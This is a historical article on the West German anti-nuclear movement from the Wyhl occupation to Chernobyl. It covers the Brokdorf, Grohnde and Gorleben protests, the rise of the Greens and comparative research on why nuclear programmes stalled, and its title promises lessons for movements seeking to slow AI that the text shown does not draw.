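# The West German anti-nuclear movement from Wyhl to Chernobyl, and what it implies for movements that want to slow AI

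## How did local opponents stop the reactor at Wyhl?

The West German anti-nuclear movement was a loose network of local groups, farmers, scientists, clergy and students who fought new nuclear power stations and waste plants from the early 1970s. Its best-known years run from February 1975, when villagers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in the far south-west, to the aftermath of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The movement helped to stop some projects and delayed many others, although Germany closed its last reactors only in April 2023. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence have since become interested in it as a precedent. Accounts of the movement usually start at Wyhl. The sociologist Dieter Rucht, whom Mutz quotes in *Volkshochschule Wyhler Wald*, argues that Wyhl rather than Chernobyl marks the crisis of West German nuclear policy.

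### The consensus before 1975

For twenty years nuclear power had hardly any political opponents in West Germany. In April 1957 eighteen leading physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, signed a declaration that opposed nuclear weapons for the West German army and called for promoting peaceful nuclear energy by every means. The Social Democrats (SPD) praised nuclear energy in their 1959 programme as a way to bring prosperity to all. Meyer, Oertel and colleagues (2024), in *Bürgerdialog Kernenergie (1974-1983)*, a historical study for the federal office for nuclear waste safety, found that even in the mid-1970s every parliamentary group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, saw no alternative to building more plants. The state did more than the market to drive nuclear power. For Gundremmingen, the first full-scale plant, which opened in 1966, public loans, guarantees and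 grants supported two thirds of the construction finance, and the federal government promised to cover 90 percent of the extra cost over coal power, up to a limit.

When the oil crisis began in October 1973, oil supplied 55 percent of West Germany's primary energy, and nearly all of it was imported. Within weeks, Chancellor Willy Brandt's government had a Fourth Atomic Programme for the period to the mid-1980s. In October 1974, the government of his successor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the 1985 target for nuclear capacity from 40,000 megawatts to 45,000, and ideally 50,000. Meeting it would require about forty plants of the largest size then under construction.

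The federal government could set such targets, but it neither built nor licensed plants. Utilities ordered them from industry, and the states (Länder) licensed them in stages, after a public hearing required by the Atomic Energy Act. Residents could then sue, and they had a strong argument from 1972, when the Federal Administrative Court ruled in a case about the Würgassen plant that the Act put protecting people above promoting nuclear energy. The court also ruled that safety had to match the state of scientific knowledge at the time of the licence. The government of Baden-Württemberg, where Wyhl lies, also part-owned the utility, Badenwerk, and objectors complained that this made it the judge of its own case.

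### From Breisach to Wyhl

Planners in Germany, France and Switzerland wanted a string of reactors along the Upper Rhine, where the three countries meet. Opposition began on the French side. In July 1970 an Alsatian teacher, Jean-Jacques Rettig, read in the newspaper that the French state utility planned to build a nuclear plant at Fessenheim. He and his wife Inge founded a committee against it with four other families, and the following April more than a thousand people marched through Fessenheim in silence. According to Milder's *Das „Beispiel Wyhl“*, Germans who had marched there set up their own groups across the Rhine when rumours spread of a very large plant near Breisach, a town beside the vineyards of the Kaiserstuhl hills. These citizens' initiatives (Bürgerinitiativen) were local groups outside the political parties, each formed around one grievance and often started by a circle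 of friends.

Two of those friends, the electrician Dieter Berstecher and the winegrower Günter Sacherer, went round the villages with meteorological reports. They warned that steam from the cooling towers would turn to fog and block the sun, leaving the grapes with too little sugar for quality wine. The growers would have only table wine to sell and would go out of business. Radiation played little part in their case. In Sacherer's village, 1,021 of 1,090 voters signed an objection, as did 889 of 891 in Berstecher's. Activists collected more than 60,000 signatures across the region in four weeks, and in September 1972 about five hundred growers and farmers drove their tractors slowly into Breisach.

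A Marxist group in Freiburg, the nearest city, sneered at all this as meek begging. Milder concedes that the critics were partly right, since such specific demands suggested that a better plant, or one further from the vines, might have satisfied the growers. But he argues that the narrow demands brought the neighbours in. The state government then did much to widen their complaint. In the same month as the tractor procession, its official gazette published a commentary predicting that the Rhine plain would soon have no room left for "living" and "recreation", which would have to move to the foothills. Villagers remembered being ordered to those same foothills in the spring of 1945 and watching from there as Allied artillery destroyed their homes.

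After a stormy hearing in October 1972, the state's economics minister, Rudolf Eberle, postponed the Breisach project, and people believed he had listened. On 19 July 1973 they learned from the radio that the plant would instead go to Wyhl, a village of some 2,700 people fifteen to twenty kilometres downriver.

Opponents at Wyhl had a network to build on. Night after night, growers and scientists met in village pubs and Freiburg halls to work through the technical questions together. They were developing counter-expertise, technical knowledge that critics gather or recruit to dispute the official experts. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories at Swarthmore College, University of Freiburg researchers put up a weather tower and concluded that the cooling towers would thicken the fog and that the plant's water use would lower the water table. The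 growers also had knowledge of their own, so a professor of agriculture from Mainz hurt the official side's case when he told them that potatoes needed more sunshine than grapes. The habit of recruiting experts outlasted the campaign, and Rucht (2022) traces the Öko-Institut, a research institute founded in 1977, to the movement around Wyhl.

More than 90,000 people signed objections to the new site. At the hearing in July 1974, the presiding official skipped whole topics and passed over people who were waiting to speak, and the objectors walked out together. Some of them returned later that day with a black-painted wooden coffin marked "Demokratie".

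A few days later, people learned that a Munich company wanted to build a lead works at Marckolsheim in Alsace, two kilometres from Wyhl on the other side of the Rhine. They already knew that lead was dangerous. In late August, 21 citizens' initiatives from Baden and Alsace met in the village of Weisweil and announced that they would occupy both sites as soon as construction began. Occupiers would knowingly break the law by taking over the ground to stop the work, and those who owned farms could have lost their livelihoods if they were sued for damages.

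They first occupied a site at Marckolsheim, on 20 September 1974. The occupiers built a round wooden "friendship house" and stayed through the winter, and on 25 February 1975 the French government banned the lead works. Rohrmoser, in *Performative Formen des Protests*, treats Marckolsheim as the blueprint for both the tactics and the publicity at Wyhl. By then the federation of initiatives had also renounced violence, partly because members expected the other side to use any violence to justify harsher measures. The initiatives had also agreed to stay neutral between political parties, whatever their members did privately.

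The village of Wyhl was itself divided over the plant. On 12 January 1975 its people voted on whether to sell the land for it, with 55 percent in favour and 43 percent against. Opponents pointed to letters threatening every resident with expropriation if the vote went against the sale. Villagers who believed the threat may have voted yes only because they preferred a sale to a seizure. Even so, the campaign did not have a solid majority in the village, and much of its strength came from places like Weisweil and Freiburg, which would have been exposed to the plant's steam without receiving any money for the land. The Global Nonviolent Action Database cites a poll in which three quarters of local people opposed the plant. That figure may include people who only had doubts, since a 1975 survey of the surrounding district found 26 percent flatly against and another 51 percent with reservations.

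### The occupation

The municipality sold the land on 11 February 1975 and construction began on the 17th, according to the chronology by the activist Schmidt (2015). The building company had handed out leaflets listing the criminal charges that occupiers would face. On the morning of 18 February (some accounts wrongly give the 19th), some 300 local people, mostly middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked to the clearing in the woods. Within an hour every machine had stopped, according to Milder's article for the Environment & Society Portal. Some of the initiatives had asked people to dress respectably, to limit the number of "Gammler" (layabouts) who might turn up and provoke the other side.

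Two days later hundreds of police came at dawn. About 150 people stood round a smouldering campfire and began to sing. The police dragged them off one at a time, then turned water cannon on those who stayed, and arrested 54.

A film crew recorded the clearance of the site. About a week later, the national broadcaster ARD showed an hour-long prime-time film about the conflict on the Upper Rhine, which ended with five minutes of this footage. Around the same time, the state premier, the Christian Democrat Hans Filbinger, was giving a different account. On 27 February he told the state parliament that without Wyhl the first lights would go out by the end of the decade. He blamed communists for the occupation and linked them to the kidnapping that morning of Peter Lorenz, a Berlin politician. Viewers could compare his account with the people they saw in the film. The journal of a staunchly conservative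 environmental league called the premier's claim a plain lie.

By then the occupiers were back. On Sunday 23 February the initiatives had held a rally that drew 20,000 to 30,000 people, depending on the source, and part of the crowd got through the barriers. Rohrmoser records slashed tyres, stones and truncheons, and farmers firing blank pistols at a police helicopter, though later legend made the scene peaceful. The officer in command withdrew his men instead of responding, and about 2,000 people took the site. Twenty-five years later it came out that the only reason the police had not cleared the site a second time was that a senior officer refused the order. His superiors transferred him, and his career was over.

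The occupiers dug a well and built a kitchen and a friendship house, 25 metres across, with room for some 600 people. Around 150 people stood guard each night, and villages took turns. In the house, the occupiers ran the "Volkshochschule Wyhler Wald", a people's college named after Germany's adult evening schools, with lectures on reactor risks, democracy and the right to protest. They invited speakers from both sides. The college continued long after the occupiers left the site, and Rupert Schaab, in a chapter of Lakeberg and Pust's *Atom. Strom. Protest*, counts about 600 events over thirteen years.

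Visitors came from all over western Europe that summer and left determined to do the same at home. They had seen the result but not the four years of leaflets and pub evenings behind it. The police had also learned from Wyhl, as protesters discovered when they tried to copy it at Brokdorf in the north.

### Why the state never built the plant

Opponents, including four local municipalities, also went to court from the start of the occupation. In March 1975 the authorities suspended the partial construction licence. In October the higher administrative court in Mannheim rejected a suit by Baden municipalities, and by then far fewer people were coming to the site. The occupiers left on 7 November, after eight and a half months, and entered talks with the state.

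The outcome was the Offenburg Agreement of 31 January 1976, in which the initiatives promised to use only political and legal means from then on. In return, the state and the company dropped prosecutions and claims for damages and agreed to commission further expert reports. Construction would stay suspended while the courts decided. The state alone would decide what to conclude from the reports, so on paper the opponents had given up their strongest means of pressure for a delay, though the delay later helped them a great deal.

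In March 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg ruled the plant unlawful because it lacked burst protection, a second, very strong casing around the reactor pressure vessel. The pressure vessel is the thick steel container that holds the fuel and the hot water around it. A reactor's emergency cooling can cope with a broken pipe but not with a burst vessel, because nothing would then hold the water over the fuel. Engineers considered such a burst so improbable that they did not design for it, but the judges held that the state could not license the plant without the casing. They based their decision on the design rather than the protests, though the protesters' side had raised the issue of the design in court.

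Five years later, the Mannheim court reversed the judgment and allowed construction. About 30,000 people demonstrated again, and the state government did not go ahead with the reactor.

The reactor was never built, partly because electricity demand grew far more slowly than planners had expected. In the early 1970s they had forecast growth of seven percent a year, enough to double demand every decade, and Filbinger's warning that the lights would go out made sense only on that assumption. With slower growth and power available from France, the utility had little reason to press for a new plant. Lothar Späth, who had visited the occupied site in 1975 as leader of the Christian Democrats in the state parliament, was now premier. At the end of 1983 he said that there was no longer any time pressure to build Wyhl. Schaab adds that no other advantage of the plant would have justified the clashes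 that building it was sure to cause.

Sources disagree about when the project ended. Rohrmoser treats Späth's remark in 1983 as the end, and *Veranstaltungen zum 50. Jahrestag der Platzbesetzung des geplanten AKW-Geländes im Wyhler Wald* (2025), by the local citizens' initiative BI Weisweil, also gives 1983. Other accounts give 1987, and Schaab says the state abandoned the plan in 1994. These are probably stages of the same withdrawal. The political decision came in 1983, and the later dates refer to when it was made official.

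Whatever explains the wider slowdown of nuclear building, the effects of protest and economics are hard to separate at Wyhl. Forecasts of electricity demand fell for the whole industry, but builders still finished the reactor at Grafenrheinfeld in Bavaria, where construction also began in 1975, and it was running by the early 1980s. Wyhl was still an empty clearing when the forecasts fell, because opponents had occupied the site and then sued. They lost the last major court case, but the reactor was never built.

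### The federal government's answer

The federal government replied with a campaign called the "Bürgerdialog Kernenergie", or citizens' dialogue on nuclear energy. Meyer and colleagues found in the files that the heads of the federal and state governments had agreed on it in November 1974, at Filbinger's urging, after the trouble over the hearings. Despite the name, they wanted to inform the public that nuclear power stations were necessary, not to hold a dialogue. Historians have often traced the campaign to later events, either the occupation or a three-week hunger strike at Wyhl in the summer of 1975 by Hartmut Gründler, a teacher from Tübingen.

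The campaign rested on what social scientists call the deficit model, the belief that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. There was already evidence against this belief. Sweden had run a similar campaign, which Rucht names as the model for the German one, and an evaluation in autumn 1974 found that participants who learned more tended to become undecided rather than favourable. A 1977 study at the Jülich nuclear research centre found that opponents were no worse informed than supporters.

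Wyhl changed the campaign. In March 1975, two weeks after the second occupation, the research minister, Hans Matthöfer, promised the citizens' initiatives a "dialogue of trust". Gründler went on hunger strike to hold Matthöfer to this promise, and ended the strike when the minister agreed to receive the protesters in Bonn that July. The ministry provided 800,000 marks for the rest of the year. It paid for advertisements and brochures that set out the government's view, but it also staged debates with speakers for and against, printed contributions from environmental groups in its own magazines, and offered grants to organisations that wanted to hold events. In August 1977, an environmental group from the Upper Rhine ran a seminar under the scheme.

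The dialogue was a real gain for critics. Officials had previously treated them as people in need of instruction, and now a federal ministry was paying for halls where their experts argued with the government's as equals. But it gave them no share in the decision. Matthöfer had invited the initiatives to bring their concerns into the "decision-making process", and many took this as an offer of a say, though he had said from the start that parties, parliaments and governments would decide. Much of the later literature therefore calls the dialogue staged or failed, but Matthöfer's biographer Werner Abelshauser credits him with earning some trust among the initiatives. Gründler remained unconvinced and kept writing open letters to ministers about their information policy. In November 1977, during the SPD's party congress in Hamburg, he burned himself to death in protest.

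## What came of the protests at Brokdorf and Gorleben, and of the new Green party?

Wyhl inspired imitators, but it also discouraged people. Freia Hoffmann, writing from southern Baden in March 1975, had heard that activists elsewhere were resigned because they thought the Kaiserstuhl villagers were unusually brave. According to Milder, Hoffmann answered by pointing to the years of groundwork behind the occupation.

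Lack of groundwork is only part of the explanation, though. At Brokdorf, a village on the lower Elbe near Hamburg, farmers and students organised for three years before construction started, but the builders and the police had learned from Wyhl too.

### Brokdorf and Grohnde, 1976–77

Work at Brokdorf began overnight, and by the morning of 26 October 1976 the site was fenced and bulldozers were running inside. More than 6,000 people came the following Saturday, and about 2,000 of them got in, using wire cutters and old rugs thrown over the barbed wire. A Lutheran minister persuaded the police to let them stay until the next day, but the police came back after dark, clubbed people, burned tents and arrested 55 of the 500 who were left. This account comes from Science for the People's *Atomkraft—Nein Danke* (1978), in which four Hamburg activists wrote as participants.

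Two weeks later 30,000 people found the site fortified with concrete walls and moats up to eight yards wide. Many had brought gas masks and motorcycle helmets. The protesters spent the day cutting one small hole in the fence, and nobody got through it. Before the third attempt, on 19 February 1977, a court banned the demonstration and the movement split over how to respond. About 20,000 people went to a permitted rally in the nearby town of Itzehoe, while 40,000 defied the ban and marched towards the site. They stopped peacefully at a police barrier two miles short of it.

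In the end, administrative courts halted construction at Brokdorf in 1977 because the builders could not show what would happen to the spent fuel, and the site stood idle until 1981.

A month after the split, on 19 March 1977, about 20,000 people went to Grohnde, near Hanover, to tear down the fence around another reactor site. They came in small, well-organised groups with saws, torches and ropes, and flew aluminium kites to keep helicopters away. They pulled out a section of fence in a tug of war, and mounted police then rode into the crowd. About 800 demonstrators and 240 police were reportedly injured.

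Such scenes are often said to have lost the movement public support. Carol Hager, in a chapter of Lakeberg and Pust, makes the more cautious claim that the violence at Brokdorf, Grohnde and later sites damaged the movement's legitimacy in the eyes of some people. The evidence for this comes mostly from inside the movement. Hans-Helmuth Wüstenhagen, who chaired the national federation of environmental citizens' initiatives (BBU), resigned in July 1977. Christoph Becker-Schaum, in the same volume, attributes the resignation both to the demonstrations that had got out of control and to Wüstenhagen's own leadership style. The Hamburg activists concluded in 1978 that "military" demonstrations had been no solution, since the demonstrators had no chance against the police. They were also concerned about the legal consequences, as two people arrested at Grohnde had received prison sentences of 12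 and 13 months.

None of this measures public opinion, and attendance suggests the opposite. Six months after Grohnde, more than 50,000 people protested against the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, though the police stopped trains and confiscated even the lemons that people carried against tear gas. Violence divided the organisers and gave the authorities a reason for bans, but large numbers of people still came to demonstrate.

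Schaab notes, however, that young, educated protesters now predominated everywhere except Gorleben, and that the mood on both sides had hardened. In 1977 the writer Robert Jungk published *Der Atomstaat* ("The Nuclear State"), which argued that a country with a nuclear industry would lose its freedoms. Readers who had encountered the police at Brokdorf readily believed this.

### Gorleben

After the Brokdorf ruling, waste became the nuclear programme's weakest point, because licences for new reactors now depended on a plan for their spent fuel. In *Modellrechnungen mit SOPKA-E für die Energiepfade der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1983), Dieter Faude, a modeller at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, wrote that this requirement and the slow planning of a waste centre had made a long halt to reactor building a real possibility. He added that politicians had by then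 downgraded nuclear power to an "option" for meeting whatever demand other sources could not.

The official plan was to build a store for spent fuel, a repository deep in a salt dome, and a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium and uranium from the fuel, all on one site. In November 1976 three federal ministers asked Ernst Albrecht, the Christian Democratic premier of Lower Saxony, to name a site immediately. On 22 February 1977 he named Gorleben, a village in the Wendland, a rural district beside the East German border. Federal officials complained in a note of the same day, *Vermerk für die 10. Kabinettsitzung* (1977), that he had ignored the federal government's repeated reservations, which the chancellor had last put to him in writing two days earlier. The federal government still accepted the site in July. A much later paper for the Deutscher Bundestag conceded that the choice had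 lacked transparency and clear criteria, which partly explained why so few people accepted it.

Opponents in the Wendland had time to build the kind of alliance that had worked at Wyhl. Landowners refused to sell, and many leased plots to citizens' initiatives from across the country. People planted trees and laid out a playground on the intended site. The opponents rejected violence against people. Schaab points out that they saw themselves as heirs of Wyhl, not of Brokdorf or Grohnde.

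In the last week of March 1979, farmers drove their tractors from the Wendland to Hanover, the state capital. On 28 March, while they were on the road, a reactor at Three Mile Island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. The same day, Albrecht's government opened a six-day hearing in Hanover, at which more than 60 scientists argued for and against the plant. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the eighteen physicists who had signed the declaration of 1957, chaired the hearing. When the trek arrived on 31 March, about 100,000 people joined it.

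Albrecht gave his answer to the state parliament on 16 May, in a speech that Deutsches Atomforum's *Rede-Gegenrede* (1979) reprints. Most of it defended the project. He said that 25 in every 10,000 West Germans died of cancer each year, and that normal operation would raise the figure for people living nearby to 25.01, or to 25.06 on the critics' highest estimate. But he refused to license the design as it stood. He required that the store for incoming fuel stay cool without relying on machinery or staff, and that the operators not keep highly radioactive waste in liquid form. Even with these changes he could not rule out an act of war or the theft of plutonium by employees, but he argued that the plant would be no more dangerous than other industry.

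His reasons for dropping the reprocessing plant were economic and political:

- Reprocessing would pay only in combination with fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. The decision on those was years away, so there was no hurry.
- Fear of nuclear plants had spread widely. The state had the legal power to build, but he thought it wrong to do so before it had convinced large parts of the population.
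- It could not convince them while politicians disagreed. Well-known Social Democrats and Free Democrats, the two parties governing in Bonn, had come out against reprocessing, as had some of their regional branches.

The movement won without persuading Albrecht, who made the decision. He called it a protest against the risks of life as such, which he attributed to the fear of death. He gave way because so many people opposed the plant, and perhaps also because he did not want to push through an unpopular federal project for his Social Democratic rivals. How much the trek contributed is uncertain, since the Harrisburg accident happened in the same week and he alluded to it himself.

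He gave up only the reprocessing part of the plan. In the same speech he offered to build a long-term store for spent fuel and to go on drilling into the salt dome, and said that a later government could take up reprocessing again. The industry soon returned to its reprocessing plans, and the project eventually moved to Wackersdorf in Bavaria.

Protesters then turned to the drilling, occupying drill site 1004 in May 1980 and declaring the "Free Republic of Wendland". *The Wendland Movement* (Noka, 2024) documents a village with a friendship house like Wyhl's, a church, a kitchen, a first-aid house, solar panels and a passport office. The police cleared it after a month with bulldozers and helicopters, and the drilling continued. The dispute led the federal government to hold a public information meeting a year later. The research ministry's transcript, *Überarbeitetes Wortprotokoll der Informationsveranstaltung*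 (BMFT, 1981), records one speaker going through the geological doubts, including gaps in the clay layers and inflows of brine. In July 1983 the federal government nevertheless decided to explore Gorleben underground and to look at no other site. That work began in 1986, according to *Zur vermeintlich geschönten Gorlebenexpertise* (2009), a statement by the nuclear waste company GNS. The authorities did not rule out the salt dome until 2020.

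### Brokdorf again

What was left of the Gorleben plan helped construction resume at Brokdorf early in 1981. The federal and state governments had agreed in 1979 and 1980 that a utility could meet the waste requirement with interim storage and progress in exploring a repository, so it no longer needed a finished reprocessing plant.

Citizens' initiatives called a demonstration for 28 February. Five days beforehand, and before the organisers had given formal notice, the local authority banned all gatherings across about 210 square kilometres. An administrative court narrowed the ban, but a higher court restored it. Estimates of the crowd that came anyway range from 50,000 to 100,000. The Christian Science Monitor's 1985 report *West Germany affirms right of citizens to demonstrate peacefully* gives 70,000. By police estimates, 200 to 300 demonstrators, separated from the rest by a ditch, fought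 with officers.

Some of the organisers challenged the ban in the country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, and won in part. The *Brokdorf Decision of the First Senate* (1985) was the court's first major ruling on freedom of assembly. The judges called this freedom indispensable in a democracy that holds few referendums, because between elections even a majority of voters has little influence. They accepted that organisers must normally give notice of a demonstration, but held that spontaneous protests need none and that a missing notice alone does not justify a ban.

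The most important part of the ruling was that peaceful demonstrators keep their right to assemble even if a few others riot or the police expect them to. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the authorities could ban practically every large demonstration, since they could almost always produce some hint of trouble. To ban one in advance, officials must show that violence is highly probable, and must first have tried every milder measure, including cooperating with the peaceful organisers. The judges cited the Gorleben trek as a model of such cooperation. They also warned demonstrators that they could win only by peaceful means because the state would always prove stronger in a fight, a conclusion the Hamburg activists had reached seven years earlier.

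The ruling did not affect the reactor. Brokdorf started up in October 1986, less than six months after Chernobyl, and ran until the end of 2021. Grohnde had been operating since 1984. In 1978 the Hamburg activists had listed Wyhl, Brokdorf, Grohnde and Esenshamm as plants that the movement had stopped at least for a time, but only Wyhl stayed stopped.

### The parliamentary inquiry

On 29 March 1979, the day after the Harrisburg accident, the Bundestag voted unanimously to set up a commission of inquiry (Enquete-Kommission) on future nuclear policy. Parliament had decided on an inquiry the previous December, to prepare its decision on the Kalkar breeder, so the accident was not the reason. The commission consisted of seven members of parliament and eight outside experts, including Günter Altner of the critics' Öko-Institut and Wolf Häfele, who had led the development of the German breeder.

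The chairman, the Social Democrat Reinhard Ueberhorst, asked supporters of nuclear power to help design an energy supply that could do without it, and opponents to name conditions under which they would accept it. The commission's resulting report, *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1980), set out four "energy paths" for the next fifty years. Two expanded nuclear power, while the other two gave it up and relied on saving energy and on renewable sources.

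This was a new way for officials to think about energy. In 1973 the government had extended past growth in a straight line and predicted that the country would use the equivalent of 610 million tonnes of coal in 1985. In 1977 the country used 372 million, slightly less than in 1973. Faude, who calculated the paths with a computer model built at Karlsruhe, said there was no longer one future but many. He worked in the centre's fast breeder project, which made it hard to dismiss the non-nuclear paths as activists' calculations.

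The members agreed on how to describe the paths and on the criteria for judging them, but not on which to take. The commission found no broad consensus for either a long-term commitment to nuclear power or abandoning it, and a majority wanted to keep the choice open. For the critics even this was an advance. Five years earlier no parliamentary group had seen an alternative to more reactors, and now a parliamentary commission had drawn up two. Researchers at the Jülich nuclear centre went on to study how acceptable each path would be to society. In *Sozialverträglichkeit unterschiedlicher Energiesysteme*, Renn, Albrecht-Lohmar and colleagues treated all four as technically possible. None of this bound the government, which went on licensing reactors.

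### The Greens

When Wüstenhagen resigned in 1977, the weekly *Die Zeit* asked whether the BBU would turn next to civil disobedience, if necessary with force against property, or to an environmental party. Many BBU members did not want a party because citizens' initiatives drew their credibility from standing outside party politics. Becker-Schaum finds that this objection of principle lasted throughout the 1970s. The first local electoral lists had little to do with reactors. One in Wilhelmshaven won 9 percent in 1972 by opposing industry on the coast, and one in Darmstadt took five council seats in 1977 by opposing a road. Both later fed into the Greens but lost members who refused to take that step.

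Even so, Becker-Schaum regards the growing strength of the anti-nuclear initiatives as the political force behind the party. Leading BBU figures, including Petra Kelly and Roland Vogt, saw an opening in the first direct elections to the European Parliament. In June 1978 a meeting in Troisdorf, which the BBU helped organise, chose a committee of 19 to prepare a Green candidacy. The Green list won 3.2 percent of the vote a year later, and its supporters founded the federal party in Karlsruhe on 12 and 13 January 1980.

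The founders had little in common beyond their opposition to nuclear power and to unlimited growth. Herbert Gruhl, who had left the Christian Democrats in 1978, had written a bestseller on the plundering of the planet and wanted a conservative ecological party. Others came from groups like Hamburg's "Colourful List", which brought together opponents of nuclear power, feminists, tenants, gay activists and members of communist groups. At Karlsruhe the two sides fought over whether Greens could also belong to a communist organisation. The left then won most of the arguments about the programme, and Gruhl quit within about a year. The party described itself as ecological, social, grassroots-democratic and non-violent, which settled, at least on paper, the dispute over violence that had remained open after the Brokdorf and Grohnde protests.

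German parties generally need 5 percent of the vote to enter a parliament. The Greens and allied lists polled as follows:

| Election | Vote share |
|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 1979 | 3.2% |
| Bremen, October 1979 | 5.1% |
| Baden-Württemberg, March 1980 | 5.3% |
| Bundestag, October 1980 | 1.5% |
| West Berlin, May 1981 | 7.2% |
| Lower Saxony, March 1982 | 6.5% |
| Hamburg, June 1982 | 7.7% |
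| Hesse, September 1982 | 8.0% |
| Bundestag, March 1983 | 5.6% |

The Greens did poorly in October 1980 partly because many sympathisers voted for Schmidt to keep out his conservative challenger, Franz Josef Strauß. Opposition to nuclear missiles then grew before the 1983 election. NATO had decided in December 1979 to station new American missiles in western Europe if talks with the Soviet Union failed, and in October 1981 some 300,000 people demonstrated against them in Bonn. People who voted Green in 1983 might have been thinking of reactors, missiles, dying forests or all three.

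The effects of the anti-nuclear and peace movements cannot be cleanly separated, because the movements shared people and methods. The peace movement modelled its planning conferences on those that anti-nuclear groups had held since May 1977, when 1,000 people from 256 groups met in Hanover. Still, the order of events allows a rough division. Opponents of nuclear power did much to build the Green party and got it into its first state parliaments before the peace movement reached its height. The party's breakthrough in the Bundestag came afterwards, and opposition to nuclear power alone probably would not have been enough to achieve it.

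The Greens were a new kind of electoral threat to the Social Democrats, who were already divided over nuclear power. At the Social Democrats' congress in December 1979, a large minority voted against Schmidt's nuclear policy. In 1982 the Greens took enough votes in Hamburg and Hesse to leave the Social Democrats without a majority of their own. Schmidt lost the chancellorship that October, and his party no longer had to defend the government's reactor programme. In December 1985, four months before Chernobyl, it formed the first coalition with the Greens, in Hesse.

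## How much did the protests and Chernobyl change nuclear policy?

Construction of West Germany's last three power reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, began in 1982, and the last of them started operating in 1989. Utilities began no new reactors in the four years before Chernobyl, so the accident cannot explain why they stopped. It may have kept them from starting again, but that is a weaker claim and harder to test. It did not end work on the three reactors already under construction, which were also the last to close.

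West German nuclear policy changed sharply in the 1970s. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a comparison of 18 countries, Kolb (2006) notes that West German authorities issued no licences to build nuclear power plants between July 1977 and July 1982.

### Protest, courts, demand and cost

Protest, lawsuits, weak demand for electricity and rising costs are all proposed explanations for the slowdown, and one could lead to the next. Opponents who sued rarely won lasting victories, but a suit could hold up work for years, and licensing officials began to examine every objection they could think of so that their permits would survive in court. As a result, approval took longer and plants cost more. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate from *Atomwirtschaft*, the industry's own magazine, that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and would have cost 6.1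 without the delays from court orders and changing safety rules. The industry had reason to blame its critics, so the estimate may overstate the cost of the delays. But demand forecasts also fell during the delays, as at Wyhl, and utilities cancelled plants that they might otherwise have finished.

Weak demand alone cannot explain why West Germany fell short of its nuclear plans. France went through the same oil crisis, yet nuclear plants supplied 70 percent of its electricity in 1988, slightly more than the 68 percent planned in 1974. West Germany had planned 47 percent and reached 34, according to figures in Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995). Britain complicates the case that protest made the difference. It had planned 43 percent and reached only 19, although its anti-nuclear movement was very weak and many of the delays came from problems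 within the industry.

Political scientists have tried to explain such differences by a country's political opportunity structure, the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for a movement to be heard and to block policy. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared how open France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany were to new demands, and how well each state could carry out its decisions. The French state was closed and strong, and protesters fought it in the streets and lost. The Swedish state was open and strong, and the American state was open and weak. In West Germany, the ministries and parties that made policy were closed to new demands, but the government was weak at carrying policy out because the federal states issued the licences and independent courts reviewed them. On this account, opponents who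 were not heard in Bonn turned to confrontation, and then found that they could delay individual plants.

The distinction also clears up a disagreement in later work. A book by Christian Joppke, as summarised in Sociology Lens' *Movements against nuclear power*, calls the German state structure exclusionary, while Kolb rates it among the most open of the eighteen. Most of West Germany's points on Kolb's index come from federalism, a strong second chamber and judicial review, which helped opponents obstruct a policy even when they had no part in making it.

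Kitschelt warned against giving the courts too much credit. By 1986 no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. Germany later had one exception, Mülheim-Kärlich on the Rhine, which ran only briefly before it permanently lost its construction permit. In other cases, opponents won only delays in court.

In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, a comparison of the United States, France and West Germany, Rucht (1990) argues that the idea of an opportunity structure is too simple to explain why opponents differed so much in who they were and how they fought. Wyhl and Grohnde support this objection. Both campaigns faced the same federal constitution and the same kind of courts, but opponents set up a people's college in the forest at Wyhl and fought a battle over a fence at Grohnde.

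### Eighteen countries compared

Most comparative studies cover four countries or fewer, and usually the same ones. Kolb compared eighteen industrial democracies in the OECD. For each, he calculated the share of planned reactors that it had cancelled or shut down before Chernobyl, so that the accident could not affect the results. He made his own count because results based on official forecasts depend on which forecast is used. West Germany fully met the nuclear capacity forecast made in 1974 but fell 32 percent short of one made in 1977. By Kolb's count, it cancelled or shut down 34 percent of its planned reactors.

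The table gives his scores for eight of the countries.

| Country | Movement strength (0–8) | Openness of institutions (0–12) | Party conflict over nuclear power (0–3) | Programme lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Sweden | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8% |
| West Germany | 8 | 8 | 2 | 34% |
| United States | 7 | 8 | 2 | 40% |
| Switzerland | 7 | 10 | 2 | 44% |
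| Netherlands | 3 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Denmark | 5 | 4 | 2 | 100% |

France and West Germany had equally strong movements, but only West Germany lost reactors. Kolb measured such links across all eighteen countries with a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1 and shows how far two rankings agree. The coefficient between movement strength and programme losses was 0.34, too low to rule out chance in so small a sample. It was 0.63 for party conflict and 0.57 for public hostility to nuclear power. It was only 0.11 for open institutions, but rose to 0.51 when he left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no nuclear power plants when protest began.

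None of those four ever built one. In the other fourteen countries the average loss was 26 percent. Preventing a first programme proved much easier than ending an existing one, probably in part because a government without plants has little money to write off. The four were also small countries with hostile publics and divided parties, which explains part of the gap.

Kolb proposes three routes by which protest can change policy. In the first, mass disruption causes a political crisis, and politicians make concessions to end it. He expects this to work only where politicians are divided and afraid of losing voters. The second route is through the courts. The third is through public opinion, which politicians either follow or lose office to others who do. He finds the third route in Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. In West German surveys between 1978 and 1984, supporters of nuclear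 power slightly outnumbered opponents, and Kolb credits disruption and the courts with changing policy there.

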